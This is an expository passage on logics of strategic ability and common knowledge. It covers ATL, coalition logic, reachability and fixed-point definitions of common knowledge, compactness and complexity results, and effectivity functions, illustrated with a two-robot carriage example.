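# Common knowledge in logics of strategic ability: truth by reachability and its effect on validity

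## Background: states, knowledge, coalitions and strategies

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what the other agents do. The agents may be people, programs, robots or countries casting votes, as long as each has actions to choose from and the outcome depends on what they all choose. Epistemic logics are formal languages for stating what agents know. A logic that combines the two can express that two agents can reach a goal, that both know they can, or that together they can make a third agent find something out.

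*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) proposed what became coalition logic, which covers a single round of simultaneous choices. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) gave it a complete set of axioms. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which covers play that continues forever, first appeared in a 1997 conference paper, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gave the full account. *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) added knowledge operators to ATL to form ATEL.

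### States and what an agent can tell apart

A small example from Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates all the definitions. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides, so it can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay in place. The carriage has three possible positions, represented by the *states* q0, q1 and q2. The atomic proposition pos0 is true only at q0, pos1 only at q1, and pos2 only at q2.

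Robot 1 perceives only the colour of the surface it stands on, and robot 2 only the texture. As a result robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 cannot tell position 0 from position 1. The *accessibility relation* ∼a records this for each agent a: it links two states when a cannot tell them apart. Here q0 ∼1 q2 and q0 ∼2 q1, so the whole picture is a short chain:

q2 —1— q0 —2— q1

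Each ∼a is an equivalence relation, so every state is linked to itself, links run in both directions, and if agent a has a link from q to q′ and one from q′ to q″, then a also has a link from q to q″.

Write M, q ⊨ φ for "φ is true at state q of model M". The clause for individual knowledge is then:

- M, q ⊨ K_a φ if and only if M, q′ ⊨ φ for every state q′ with q ∼a q′.

At q0, robot 1 knows that the carriage is not at position 1 (K_1 ¬pos1), because ¬pos1 holds at both q0 and q2. It does not know that the carriage is at position 0, because pos0 fails at q2. At q1, robot 1 knows the carriage's position, because its only link from q1 leads back to q1.

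Every state is linked to itself (q ∼a q), so whatever an agent knows is true. Linked states have links to exactly the same states, so an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ, and an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. The clause for knowledge also makes agents know every logical consequence of what they know, which is an idealisation, since no real reasoner does this.

There are two simple ways to combine the knowledge of the members of a group A. E_A φ means that everyone in A knows φ. Its relation is the union of the members' relations, so a state counts as possible if at least one member cannot rule it out. D_A φ means that the members of A would know φ if they pooled their information. Its relation is the intersection, so a state counts as possible only if no member can rule it out. At q0 neither robot knows the position, but D_{1,2} pos0 is true because robot 2 can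 exclude q2 and robot 1 can exclude q1.

Everyone in a group can know something without everyone knowing that everyone knows it. Suppose the carriage is at position 1, in state q1. Robot 1 knows the carriage's position, and robot 2 considers only q0 and q1 possible, so both know that the carriage is not at position 2, and E_{1,2} ¬pos2 is true at q1. But at q0, which robot 2 considers possible, robot 1 could not exclude position 2. Robot 2 therefore does not know that robot 1 knows ¬pos2, and E_{1,2} E_{1,2} ¬pos2 is false at q1. Common knowledge, defined next, requires that everyone knows the fact, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every depth.

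### Joint actions and transitions

A model of action has to assign a result to every combination of the agents' actions. Pauly explains why it is not enough to give each agent a separate relation, as models of knowledge do, that leads from a state to the states the agent can bring about. If agent 1 can act to bring about one state and agent 2 can act to bring about another, the relations do not determine what happens when both act at once.

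A *concurrent game structure* does this. It consists of

- a finite set Agt of agents, a set St of states, and a valuation that fixes which atomic propositions are true at which states;
- a set of actions, and for each agent a and state q a nonempty set d(a, q) of actions available to a at q;
- a transition function o, which takes a state and one available action for every agent and returns exactly one next state.

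In the carriage model each robot can push or wait at every state. The robots are equally strong, so the carriage stays where it is if both push or both wait. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one position in that robot's direction. With robot 1's action first, the transition function is:

| State | push, push | push, wait | wait, push | wait, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 | q0 |
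| q1 | q1 | q2 | q0 | q1 |
| q2 | q2 | q0 | q1 | q2 |

### Strategies, outcomes and the ability operator

A *strategy* for agent a is a plan that fixes an available action for every situation a may be in. Alur and colleagues let the plan depend on the whole sequence of states so far. Many later authors, including Jamroga and Ågotnes in *Constructive Knowledge*, let it depend only on the current state. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that the two definitions make the same formulas true for ATL proper, but not once agents have imperfect information. A coalition A is any set of agents considered as acting together, and a strategy for A consists of one strategy for each member.

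Fix a strategy s_A and a starting state q. The members' actions are now settled, but the other agents may still do anything available to them. The *outcomes* of s_A from q, written out(q, s_A), are all the infinite sequences of states that can result. The clause for ability is:

- M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ if and only if there is a strategy s_A such that φ holds on every sequence in out(q, s_A).

Here φ describes what happens over time. Xφ means that φ holds at the next state, Gφ means that φ holds now and at every later state, and Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later state. Only the first action affects the next state, so the clause for X concerns a single round. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, written [A]φ in coalition logic, is true at q when the members of A have a joint action such that, whatever the remaining agents do, the resulting state satisfies φ.

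The order of the quantifiers, "there is … such that for all …", matters. Alur and colleagues present it as a game in which a protagonist first picks the actions for A and an antagonist then picks everybody else's. The coalition has to succeed even against opponents who move as if they had seen its choice. For example, when the carriage is at q0, robot 1 can keep it there for one step by choosing the same action as robot 2, but only if it knows robot 2's choice first. If robot 1 pushes, the next state may be q0 or q1, and if it waits, the next state may be q0 or q2. Neither action guarantees pos0, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X pos0 is false at q0. If the quantifiers were reversed ("for all actions of robot 2 there is an action of robot 1"), the claim would be true.

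Even so, robot 2 cannot force the carriage to leave, because it faces the same pairs of possible next states and q0 is in both. So neither robot can guarantee pos0, and neither can guarantee ¬pos0, which is normal when agents move at the same time.

Starting from q0, robot 1 can also keep the carriage away from position 1 for ever. It waits at q0, so that the carriage can only stay or go to q2, and it pushes at q2, so that the carriage can only stay or return to q0. Therefore ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is true at q0. The empty coalition and the coalition of all agents give familiar operators. [∅]φ is true when every possible next state satisfies φ, and [Agt]φ is true when at least one does, because all the agents together control the transition completely.

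### Knowledge and ability in the same model

A model for ATEL is a game structure together with an accessibility relation for each agent. (Van der Hoek and Wooldridge used a slightly different format, in which an agent's choice is a set of states and the choices of all agents overlap in exactly one state. The version with explicit actions is now the common one.) The semantic clauses do not change, and the knowledge and ability operators can be nested in either order. A coalition can have knowledge as its goal. For example, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X K_1 pos1 is true at q0, because if robot 1 pushes once while robot 2 waits, robot 1 will know that the carriage is in position 1. An agent can also know about an ability, as in K_1 ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1, which is true at q0 because robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 starting from either q0 or q2.

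The second formula relies on robot 1 waiting at q0 and pushing at q2, even though it cannot tell those two states apart. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe this as a fundamental problem with ATEL: any function from states to available actions counts as a strategy, including functions the agent could not follow. Most later systems admit only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. The ATEL clause for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ does not mention the links, so every general law of ATL also holds in ATEL.

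### Two laws of coalition power

Two such laws will serve as test cases. In the one-step notation they are:

- *Larger coalitions.* If A ⊆ B, then [A]φ → [B]φ.
- *Superadditivity.* If A and B have no member in common, then ([A]φ ∧ [B]ψ) → [A ∪ B](φ ∧ ψ).

The first holds because B can use any joint action of A that guarantees φ, with the extra members of B doing anything available to them. Every state that can result could also have resulted from A's action alone, so φ holds at all of them. For the second, suppose A has an action that guarantees φ and B has an action that guarantees ψ. No agent belongs to both coalitions, so the two actions combine into one action of A ∪ B. Whatever the other agents do, the next state is a possible result of each action, so it satisfies both formulas.

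At q0 robot 1 can exclude position 2 by pushing, and robot 2 can exclude position 1 by pushing. If both push, the carriage stays at position 0, which neither could guarantee alone. The law requires the coalitions A and B to be disjoint. It fails if both are {1}, because robot 1 can exclude position 2 by pushing or position 1 by waiting, but cannot exclude both positions in one move.

Similar arguments work for goals that extend over time. If A can keep φ true for ever and a disjoint B can keep ψ true for ever, then A ∪ B can keep both true for ever. If A can instead make φ true eventually and B can make ψ true eventually, their combined strategy makes each true at some point, but perhaps never at the same point.

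The laws establish that a suitable joint action exists, but there may be several. To hold the carriage at position 0, the robots can both push or both wait, and if they choose different plans, the carriage moves. Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, observes that coalition logic and ATL bypass coordination problems of this kind, apparently by assuming that coalition members can communicate with perfect reliability.

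### Truth, validity and two decision problems

The results about the carriage all concern truth at a state of one model, but the laws concern validity. A formula is *valid* in a class of models when it is true at every state of every model in the class. A law stated with φ and ψ is valid when every substitution of formulas for φ and ψ gives a valid formula.

A formula can be true at every state of one model and still not be valid. In the carriage model, pos0 → D_{1,2} pos0 is true at all three states because the robots' pooled information always identifies the position. If the model is changed so that robot 2 cannot tell any of the positions apart, the pooled information no longer distinguishes q0 from q2, and the formula is false at q0. The changed model is a *countermodel*, and one countermodel is enough to show that a formula is not valid. The formula K_1 φ → D_{1,2} φ is valid, because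 every link in the intersection of the two robots' relations is also in robot 1's relation.

Which formulas are valid also depends on the class of models. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that three assumptions built into concurrent game structures are too strong: every coalition always has an available joint action, available actions of disjoint coalitions always combine into an available joint action, and each complete joint action has exactly one result. The proof of superadditivity used the second assumption. Wang and Dou (2026), in *The Lattice of Coalition Logics Between MCL and CL*, give a small model in which both that assumption and superadditivity fail. Agents a and b each have actions 0 and 1 at a state r, but the only available pairs are (0, 0), which leads to u, and (1, 1), which leads to v. Let p be true only at u and p′ only at v. Agent a guarantees p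 by choosing 0, since b can then only choose 0 as well, and b guarantees p′ by choosing 1. But no state satisfies both, so a and b together cannot guarantee p ∧ p′. The law of larger coalitions still holds without the second assumption, because an available action of A is part of at least one complete joint action that has a result, and B can play its own part of that joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) explains that each law corresponds exactly to a property of the function that assigns coalitions their powers, so one can drop either property and see which formulas stop being valid. From here on, the class is concurrent game structures with equivalence relations, unless the text names another.

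Truth and validity each give rise to a computational problem. The problem for truth is *model checking*, which is deciding whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite model. For ATL, a program can do this by working with sets of states. To find where ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 holds, it starts with the states where ¬pos1 holds, {q0, q2}, and deletes any state from which robot 1 cannot force the next state to lie in the set. Here it deletes nothing, so the formula holds at exactly q0 and q2. Alur and colleagues showed that this method takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, and van der Hoek and Wooldridge proved that model checking stays polynomial for ATEL. The number of transitions can be large, though, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions at every state.

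*Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding, given only a formula, whether it is true at some state of some model in the class. A formula φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable. The search now covers all models in the class, which usually takes more computation. Pauly proved that the problem for coalition logic is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He attributed the difficulty to agents' ability to combine their strategies when they form a coalition.

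## Common knowledge as reachability

When the carriage is at position 1, both robots know that it is not at position 2, but robot 2 does not know that robot 1 knows this. The fact is therefore not common knowledge, which would require that both robots know it, that both know that they both know it, and so on at every depth.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969). The BOK-Project's study guide *Knowledge Within a Group* (2009) retells one of his examples. Suppose everyone drives on the right because they know that all the others do, but each driver falsely believes that the others do so from habit and would continue regardless of what they expected other drivers to do. Lewis argues that this is not really a convention, even though everyone knows that everyone drives on the right. He concludes that a convention requires the whole endless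 series of levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Morris Friedell had already analysed the notion mathematically in a 1967 technical report. In 1976, Robert Aumann gave another definition, which economists now usually use.

### Three definitions

E_A^1 φ stands for E_A φ, and E_A^(k+1) φ stands for E_A E_A^k φ, so the exponent counts how many times "everyone in A knows that" occurs. There are three standard ways to say when C_A φ is true at a state s.

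- *Infinite list:* E_A^k φ is true at s for every k = 1, 2, 3, …
- *Reachability:* φ is true at every state reachable from s for A.
- *Greatest fixed point:* s belongs to the largest set X of states that solves X = E_A(φ ∧ X). The right-hand side stands for the set of states from which every link of every member of A leads to a state that satisfies φ and lies in X.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines common knowledge by an infinite list: everyone in A knows φ, everyone in A knows that everyone in A knows φ, and so on. No formula can be infinitely long, so the language needs a new symbol, C_A, with its own truth clause.

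*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) proves that the formulas in the list E_A φ, E_A^2 φ, … are all true at a state s exactly when φ is true at every state reachable from s. The proof first shows by induction that E_A^k φ is true at s exactly when φ is true at every state at the end of a chain of k links from s. For k = 1, this is the clause for E_A. If it holds for k, then E_A^(k+1) φ is true at s exactly when φ is true at every state k links from any state u that is one link from s. These are the states k + 1 links from s. Since every reachable state is at the end of some finite chain, the result follows. The proof works for any links, even if they are not equivalence relations.

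In the carriage model, q2 —1— q0 —2— q1, every state is reachable from every other, so at each state the robots commonly know exactly what is true at all three. For example, they commonly know that the carriage is not in two positions at once, but they do not commonly know ¬pos2, even at q1, where both robots know it.

For the third definition, let R be the set of states from which every reachable state satisfies φ. R solves the equation because a state is in R exactly when every state one link away satisfies φ and is in R. Now let X be any solution and s a state in X. Every state one link from s satisfies φ and is in X, so the same is true of the states one link further, and so on along any chain. Hence φ holds at every state reachable from s, and s is in R. R therefore contains every solution, so it is the largest.

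The word "largest" is needed because the equation usually has several solutions. If φ is true at all three positions of the carriage, the set of all three states is a solution, but so is the empty set, since no state has all its links leading into the empty set.

One can also compute the largest solution from above, by starting with all states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round leaves the states where E_A φ is true, the second leaves those where E_A φ and E_A^2 φ are both true, and round k leaves those where the first k items of the list are all true. In ordinary models, the states that remain in every round already form a solution, because everyone knows each item on an infinite list exactly when everyone knows the whole list. Both mean that all linked states satisfy all the items. Some operators resembling "everyone knows" lack this property, and for constructive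 knowledge, where one strategy has to work at several states at once, the definitions are not equivalent.

### Aumann's partitions

Aumann defines common knowledge using partitions of the states instead of formulas and links. Each agent's equivalence relation partitions the states into cells, with two states in the same cell when the agent cannot tell them apart. Robot 1's cells are {q0, q2} and {q1}, and robot 2's are {q0, q1} and {q2}. One partition is coarser than another if it results from merging cells of the other. Aumann takes the finest partition that is coarser than every agent's, which merges cells only where necessary. An event is a set of states, and it is common knowledge at s when it contains every state in s's cell of this partition.

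For the robots, {q0, q2} and {q0, q1} share q0, so they must merge into a single cell with all three states. In general, the cell containing s is the set of states reachable from s. Any common coarsening must keep linked states together, and therefore whole chains of them, and the partition by reachability merges nothing else. Fagin and colleagues point out that this makes common knowledge of an event easier to check, because one tests a single inclusion between two sets instead of going through an infinite list.

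### Chains with no links

The definitions above count only chains of one or more links, so the relation behind C_A is the transitive closure of the union of the members' relations. The closure is needed because the union may not be transitive, even when each agent's relation is. For example, q2 is linked to q0 and q0 to q1, but neither robot has a link from q2 to q1.

Some authors also allow the chain of length zero from s to itself. This makes the relation reflexive, so C_A φ requires φ at s. It makes no difference for equivalence relations, since every state already has a link to itself, but it matters for belief, where an agent may fail to consider the actual state possible. Let p be false at s and true at t, and let every agent's only links run from s to t and from t to t. At s everyone wrongly believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. C p is therefore true at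 s if chains need at least one link, but false if the chain of length zero is allowed.

The BOK-Project warns its students that C φ implies φ in Meyer and van der Hoek's textbook but not in that of Fagin and colleagues. The choice matters little as long as it is explicit. The reflexive version, in which the implication holds, is φ ∧ C_A φ when written with the non-reflexive C_A, and the non-reflexive version is equivalent to everyone in A knowing the reflexive one. The fixed-point equation is x = E_A(φ ∧ x) for the non-reflexive version and x = φ ∧ E_A x for the reflexive one.

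### The axioms

Two principles characterise C_A, given the usual axioms for knowledge:

- *Fixed-point axiom:* C_A φ → E_A(φ ∧ C_A φ).
- *Induction rule:* from ψ → E_A(φ ∧ ψ), infer ψ → C_A φ.

By the axiom, C_A φ is stable, meaning that once φ is common knowledge, everyone knows φ and knows that it is common knowledge. By the rule, any other condition ψ that is stable in this way implies C_A φ. Both are sound for the reasons already given for the set R, again with no assumption about the links.

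The converse of the axiom, E_A(φ ∧ C_A φ) → C_A φ, is also valid and derivable. Let ψ be E_A(φ ∧ C_A φ). By the axiom, C_A φ implies ψ, so φ ∧ C_A φ implies φ ∧ ψ. Since E_A preserves provable implications, E_A(φ ∧ C_A φ) implies E_A(φ ∧ ψ). In other words, ψ → E_A(φ ∧ ψ), and ψ → C_A φ follows by the rule.

The premise of the rule must be a theorem or hold throughout the model, not just at one state. Let both φ and ψ be ¬pos2. At q1, the implication ¬pos2 → E_{1,2} ¬pos2 is true but C_{1,2} ¬pos2 is false, because the implication fails one link away, at q0. An axiom can replace the rule if it assumes that the implication is common knowledge. With the reflexive version of C_A, the axiom C_A(φ → E_A φ) → (φ → C_A φ) is valid.

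The rule also explains how a group can acquire infinitely many levels of knowledge at once. Let ψ be the statement that someone trustworthy has announced φ in front of the whole group. If ψ is true, everyone in the group knows both φ and ψ. So ψ → E_A(φ ∧ ψ) holds, and by the rule φ is common knowledge whenever ψ is true. Lewis's definition has a similar structure. It requires a state of affairs S such that everyone has reason to believe S holds, and S indicates to everyone both that φ is true and that everyone has reason to believe S holds.

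Common knowledge also has the truth and introspection properties of individual knowledge, but under weaker conditions on the links between states. A relation is reflexive if every state has a link to itself, symmetric if every link runs both ways, and transitive if, whenever two links in a row lead from one state to another, a direct link does too.

| Principle | Links needed for K_a | Links needed for C_A |
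|---|---|---|
| Truth: what is known is true | reflexive | reflexive |
| Positive introspection: what is known is known to be known | transitive | no condition |
| Negative introspection: what is not known is known not to be known | symmetric and transitive | symmetric |

Truth requires s to be reachable from itself, and reflexive links for one member of A are enough. Positive introspection needs no condition on the links, because joining two chains gives another chain, so any state reachable from a reachable state is also reachable from s. For negative introspection, suppose C_A φ fails at s because φ is false at some reachable state t. If the links are symmetric, s is reachable from any state u that is reachable from s. Then t is reachable from u through s, so C_A φ fails at u too.

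Without symmetry, this last argument has a countermodel with one agent. Let s have links to itself, t and u, let t and u have links only to themselves, and let p be false only at t. Then C p fails at s because t is reachable from s. But C p holds at u, which is also reachable from s, so it is not common knowledge at s that C p fails.

### How many levels are enough?

Take states s0, s1, …, sn in a row, with links that belong alternately to agents 1 and 2, and let p be false only at sn:

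s0 —1— s1 —2— s2 —1— … — sn

Every state also has links to itself. The alternation keeps the relations transitive without adding further links, since no agent ever has two links in a row. (If all the links belonged to agent 1, transitivity would link s0 directly to sn, and agent 1 would not know p at s0.)

Chains of n − 1 links from s0 reach only the states s0 to s(n−1), where p is true, so E^(n−1) p holds at s0. A chain of n links can reach sn, where p is false, so E^n p fails at s0. The carriage model is the case n = 2, with q1 as the first state, q2 as the last, ¬pos2 as p, and the robots' numbers swapped.

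For a fixed finite model, some level is always enough. The BOK-Project includes an exercise to prove that E^n φ and C φ are equivalent in every model with n states and equivalence relations. If n is at least 2, n − 1 levels are enough, because a shortest chain never visits a state twice. The row of states above shows that fewer levels are not always enough. If the row goes on forever and p is false only at its one end, no single level works for the whole model, because a state k links from that end has E^(k−1) p but not C p. By contrast, Halpern and Moses observe that if processors all read one shared memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, E p already amounts to C p.

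Such long chains also arise in the muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses analyse. In the puzzle, k of n children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy themselves. If the children are truthful and reason perfectly, they all answer "no" to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy ones answer "yes" to the k-th.

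Let m be the fact that at least one child is muddy, and let k be the number of muddy children. A child's link joins states that differ at most in whether that child is muddy, so the actual state is k links away from the state in which nobody is muddy, the only one where m is false. Before the father speaks, E^(k−1) m therefore holds and E^k m does not. With two muddy children, each sees the other and knows m, but considers it possible that the other sees no mud. The muddy children need E^k m to work out that they are muddy, and the father's public announcement makes it true. When k > 1, every child already knew m, so telling each of them secretly would not have helped.

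### Compactness fails

A logic is *compact* if a set of formulas is satisfiable, meaning that all its members are true together at some state of some model, whenever each of its finite subsets is. Epistemic logic without C_A is compact. With common knowledge for a group of two or more agents, the following set is a counterexample:

{E p, E^2 p, E^3 p, …, ¬C p}

Any finite part of the set contains only finitely many of the formulas E^k p. Let m be the largest exponent among them, or 1 if there are none, and take the row of states with n = m + 1. The formula E^m p is true at s0, and so are all the lower levels, because knowledge implies truth. C p is false at s0 because sn is reachable. The finite part is therefore satisfiable, but the whole set is not, because C p is true at any state where every E^k p is true.

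C p follows from the infinite list of premises E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on, but no sound proof system with finite proofs can derive it from that list. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, and the row of states shows that C p does not follow from any finite selection of them. A rule that took the entire list as its premises would allow the derivation, but proofs using it would be infinite. A finitary system can still achieve *weak completeness*, which means that it proves every valid formula. *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents* (Halpern and Shore, 2018) shows that the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule, together with suitable axioms for K_a and E_A, achieve this for several classes of models, including models with arbitrary links and models with equivalence relations.

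The usual completeness proof also has to change. For ordinary epistemic logic, one builds a single large model whose states are the maximal consistent sets of formulas, and shows that a formula is true at a state exactly when it belongs to that state. An infinite set counts as consistent if all its finite subsets are. The counterexample above is consistent by this definition, so some state of the large model would contain it. But p would have to be true at everything reachable from that state, so ¬C p would belong to the state and yet be false there.

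The remedy is to use only the formulas relevant to the one in question. The BOK-Project gives such a proof but leaves several lemmas as exercises. Starting from a formula φ that the system cannot prove, one collects its subformulas and their negations, then adds E C ψ for every C ψ and K_a ψ for every E ψ. The collection is finite, so it has finitely many maximal consistent subsets, and these become the states. Agent a has a link from Γ to Δ when Δ contains every ψ for which Γ contains K_a ψ.

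The hard step is to show that if ψ is true at every state reachable from Γ, then C ψ belongs to Γ. Let W be the set of states from which every reachable state, including the state itself, satisfies ψ. Each state is a finite set of formulas, so the conjunction of its members describes it, and the disjunction of these conjunctions describes W. Call that disjunction w. No link leads out of W, so w → E w is provable in the system. So is w → ψ, because every state in W contains ψ. The induction rule then yields w → C ψ, and since Γ is in W, Γ contains C ψ. With infinitely many states, there might be no formula w to apply the rule to. If the language also has coalition operators, the finite set of states needs transitions that make the right ability formulas true.

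### The price in computation

The finite construction gives a method for deciding satisfiability, since an unprovable formula fails in a model whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length. The method is slow, and no method is much faster. For two or more agents, satisfiability in epistemic logic without common knowledge is complete for PSPACE, as it is for coalition logic. With common knowledge it is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^f(n), where n is the length of the input and f is some polynomial. Halpern and Shore show that some algorithm decides satisfiability within 2^(c|φ|) steps, where |φ| is the length of the formula and c is a constant. They also show that if the language has a common knowledge operator for a group with at least two members, every algorithm needs at least 2^(d|φ|) steps on infinitely many formulas, for some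 constant d > 0. An operator for a group of one adds nothing when links are equivalence relations, since C_{a} φ is then equivalent to K_a φ.

Without C_A, a formula with d nested knowledge operators concerns only states up to d links away, so a program can search for a model one branch at a time, to depth d, reusing the same memory for each branch. A formula with C_A can place a condition on every reachable state. For example, let m atomic propositions stand for the digits of a binary number. A formula of length polynomial in m can express that the present state has the number 0, and that it is common knowledge that every state with a number below 2^m − 1 has a link to a state with the next number. Any model of this formula contains a chain of 2^m different states, which is too long to store in polynomial memory. The lower bound also requires formulas that force the chains to branch.

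Halpern and Shore's bounds do not depend on the number of agents in a group, which may be infinite. But they assume that their algorithm can look up certain facts about how groups overlap. They show that any algorithm for satisfiability needs some such facts, because the formula ¬E_A p ∧ E_B p is satisfiable exactly when A has a member who is not in B. Deciding whether the formula is satisfiable therefore also decides whether A has such a member.

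Model checking does not become harder in this way. To decide whether C_A φ is true at a state of a given finite model, a program follows the links of A's members from that state and checks φ at each state it reaches.

### Other logics and other mixtures

Two recent papers change the setting in which common knowledge is studied, and so show which of its features depend on that setting. Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which "φ or not φ" is not a general law. On one reading he offers, the states are stages in the growth of mathematics, and a statement is true at a state if someone has proved it by then. His models therefore add to the agents' links an order ≤ between states, which represents the growth of information. They also require that if w ≤ v and agent a has a link from v to u, then a has a link from w to u. Moving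 to a later state can therefore only remove possibilities, so agents never lose knowledge.

Zenger defines C by reachability, allowing chains of length zero. The fixed-point principle holds in the form C φ ↔ (φ ∧ E C φ), and an induction rule is sound. Compactness still fails, so his completeness proof also uses finite models. The row of states above is one of his models if each state is ≤ only itself. Validity remains decidable in exponential time, and none of this depends on classical logic.

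The status of C φ ∨ ¬C φ does change. For arbitrary links, for reflexive links, and for links that are reflexive and transitive, a disjunction is valid in Zenger's logics only if one of its two parts is valid. Neither C p nor ¬C p is valid, so C p ∨ ¬C p is not valid: it may be unsettled, at a given stage, whether something is common knowledge. With equivalence relations, excluded middle holds again for knowledge and common knowledge, though not for formulas in general. If w ≤ v, reflexivity and the connecting condition give every agent a link from w to v. Symmetry and transitivity then give w and v exactly the same links, so an agent's knowledge never changes as information grows. Zenger describes such agents as hyper-skeptical mathematicians, who distrust every theorem proved after the first stage. This seems a serious drawback of requiring negative introspection, and it suggests that equivalence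 relations, which are harmless in the classical setting, are a much stronger assumption here.

*Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge* (Shi 2025) keeps classical logic and lets common and distributed knowledge build on each other by allowing any finite combination of intersections of relations and closures of their unions. In Shi's example, Bob and Carter are partners in a card game and commonly know which card they share, while Alice holds another. Alice looks at the shared card, Bob and Carter each look at hers, and everyone sees who looks at what. Alice now has her own information pooled with what Bob and Carter commonly knew. Bob and Carter each have their own information pooled with Alice's, and one can ask what is common knowledge between the two of them.

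After the exchange, Bob and Carter have common knowledge of at least everything Alice now knows. They have pooled their information with hers, so each link that either of them still has is also one of Alice's original links. A chain of these links therefore amounts to a single original link of Alice's, because her relation is transitive. It is also a chain of Bob's and Carter's original links. So Alice still considers possible whatever Bob and Carter can reach together.

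The reverse can fail, and the carriage model is again a countermodel. Suppose Bob has robot 1's links, Carter has robot 2's, and Alice can recognise q0 but cannot tell q1 from q2. After the exchange, Bob and Carter can tell all three states apart, so at q2 they commonly know pos2. Alice still cannot exclude q1, because she learned only what Bob and Carter commonly knew before the exchange, when q1 was reachable from q2 for them.

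The comparison between Alice and the partners requires transitive links, but the fixed-point axiom does not. The simpler law that a one-member group's common knowledge is just that member's knowledge also requires transitive links and, in Shi's version of C, reflexive ones. Shi gives complete axioms for equivalence relations and for relations that are only reflexive and transitive. The completeness is weak in both cases. Strong completeness is impossible because the row of states s0, …, sn is also a model of his logic.

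## Adding coalition power to common-knowledge logic

The simplest way to combine common knowledge with coalition power is to put both operators into one language without changing their meanings. Ågotnes and Alechina (2015) worked out the theory of this combination, *epistemic coalition logic*, in *Coalition Logic with Individual, Distributed and Common Knowledge*. Formulas of epistemic coalition logic can contain [A]φ, K_a φ, C_A φ and D_A φ, nested in any order, so the logic is the part of ATEL that concerns a single round of play. Because the operators keep their meanings, every law of coalition logic and every law of common knowledge stays valid. It was not known whether the two sets of laws together were enough to prove every valid formula of the combined language.

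### Effectivity functions

The models represent what coalitions can achieve, but not the actions they use to achieve it. An *effectivity function* assigns to each state q and coalition A a collection E(q)(A) of sets of states. A set X belongs to this collection when A can force the next state to lie in X, whatever the other agents do.

In the carriage model at q0, robot 1 can push, which leaves q0 and q1 as possible next states, or wait, which leaves q0 and q2. So E(q0)({1}) contains {q0, q1}, {q0, q2} and {q0, q1, q2}. Robot 2 has the same collection. The empty coalition can force only {q0, q1, q2}. Both robots together can force any single state, so their collection contains all seven nonempty sets.

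Not every assignment of collections makes sense as a description of power, so Ågotnes and Alechina require six conditions, five of which correspond to axioms of coalition logic. In the table, the formula ⊥ is false everywhere and the formula ⊤ is true everywhere.

| Condition | In plain words | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | No coalition can force the empty set, since there is always a next state. | ¬[A]⊥ |
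| Safety | Every coalition can force the set of all states. | [A]⊤ |
| Maximality | If the next state is not certain to lie outside X, all agents together can force X. | ¬[∅]¬φ → [Agt]φ |
| Monotonicity | A coalition that can force X can force every larger set. | [A](φ ∧ ψ) → [A]ψ |
| Superadditivity | If disjoint coalitions can force X and Y, together they can force the overlap of X and Y. | ([A]φ ∧ [B]ψ) → [A ∪ B](φ ∧ ψ), for disjoint A and B |
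| Principality | Among the sets that the empty coalition can force, one is a subset of all the others. | none |

The law of larger coalitions follows from two of the conditions, so it is not on the list. Suppose A is part of B and can force X. Safety guarantees that the members of B outside A can force the set of all states, and superadditivity then lets B force the overlap of that set with X, which is X.

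Principality was added later. Every game produces a function that satisfies the first five conditions, but *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, shows that in some infinite cases a function can satisfy all five without coming from a game. This corrects Pauly's theorem that the functions satisfying the five conditions are exactly those that come from games, which Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) count among the best-known connections between modal logic and games. For example, let the states be the natural numbers. Let every coalition smaller than Agt be able to force exactly the sets that lack only finitely many numbers, and let Agt be able to force exactly the infinite sets. The first five conditions hold, but no game gives these powers, because in a game all the agents together determine a single next state and so can force a set with one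 member.

Functions that meet all six conditions are called *truly playable*. If there are finitely many states, the sixth condition follows from the other five. Superadditivity, applied with both coalitions empty, implies that if the empty coalition can force two sets, it can also force their intersection. It can force only finitely many sets, so repeating this step shows that it can force the intersection of them all, which is contained in each.

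### The two truth clauses

Write ‖φ‖ for the set of states where φ is true. The clauses are then:

| Formula | True at q when |
|---|---|
| [A]φ | ‖φ‖ is a member of E(q)(A) |
| C_A φ | ‖φ‖ contains every state reachable from q for A |

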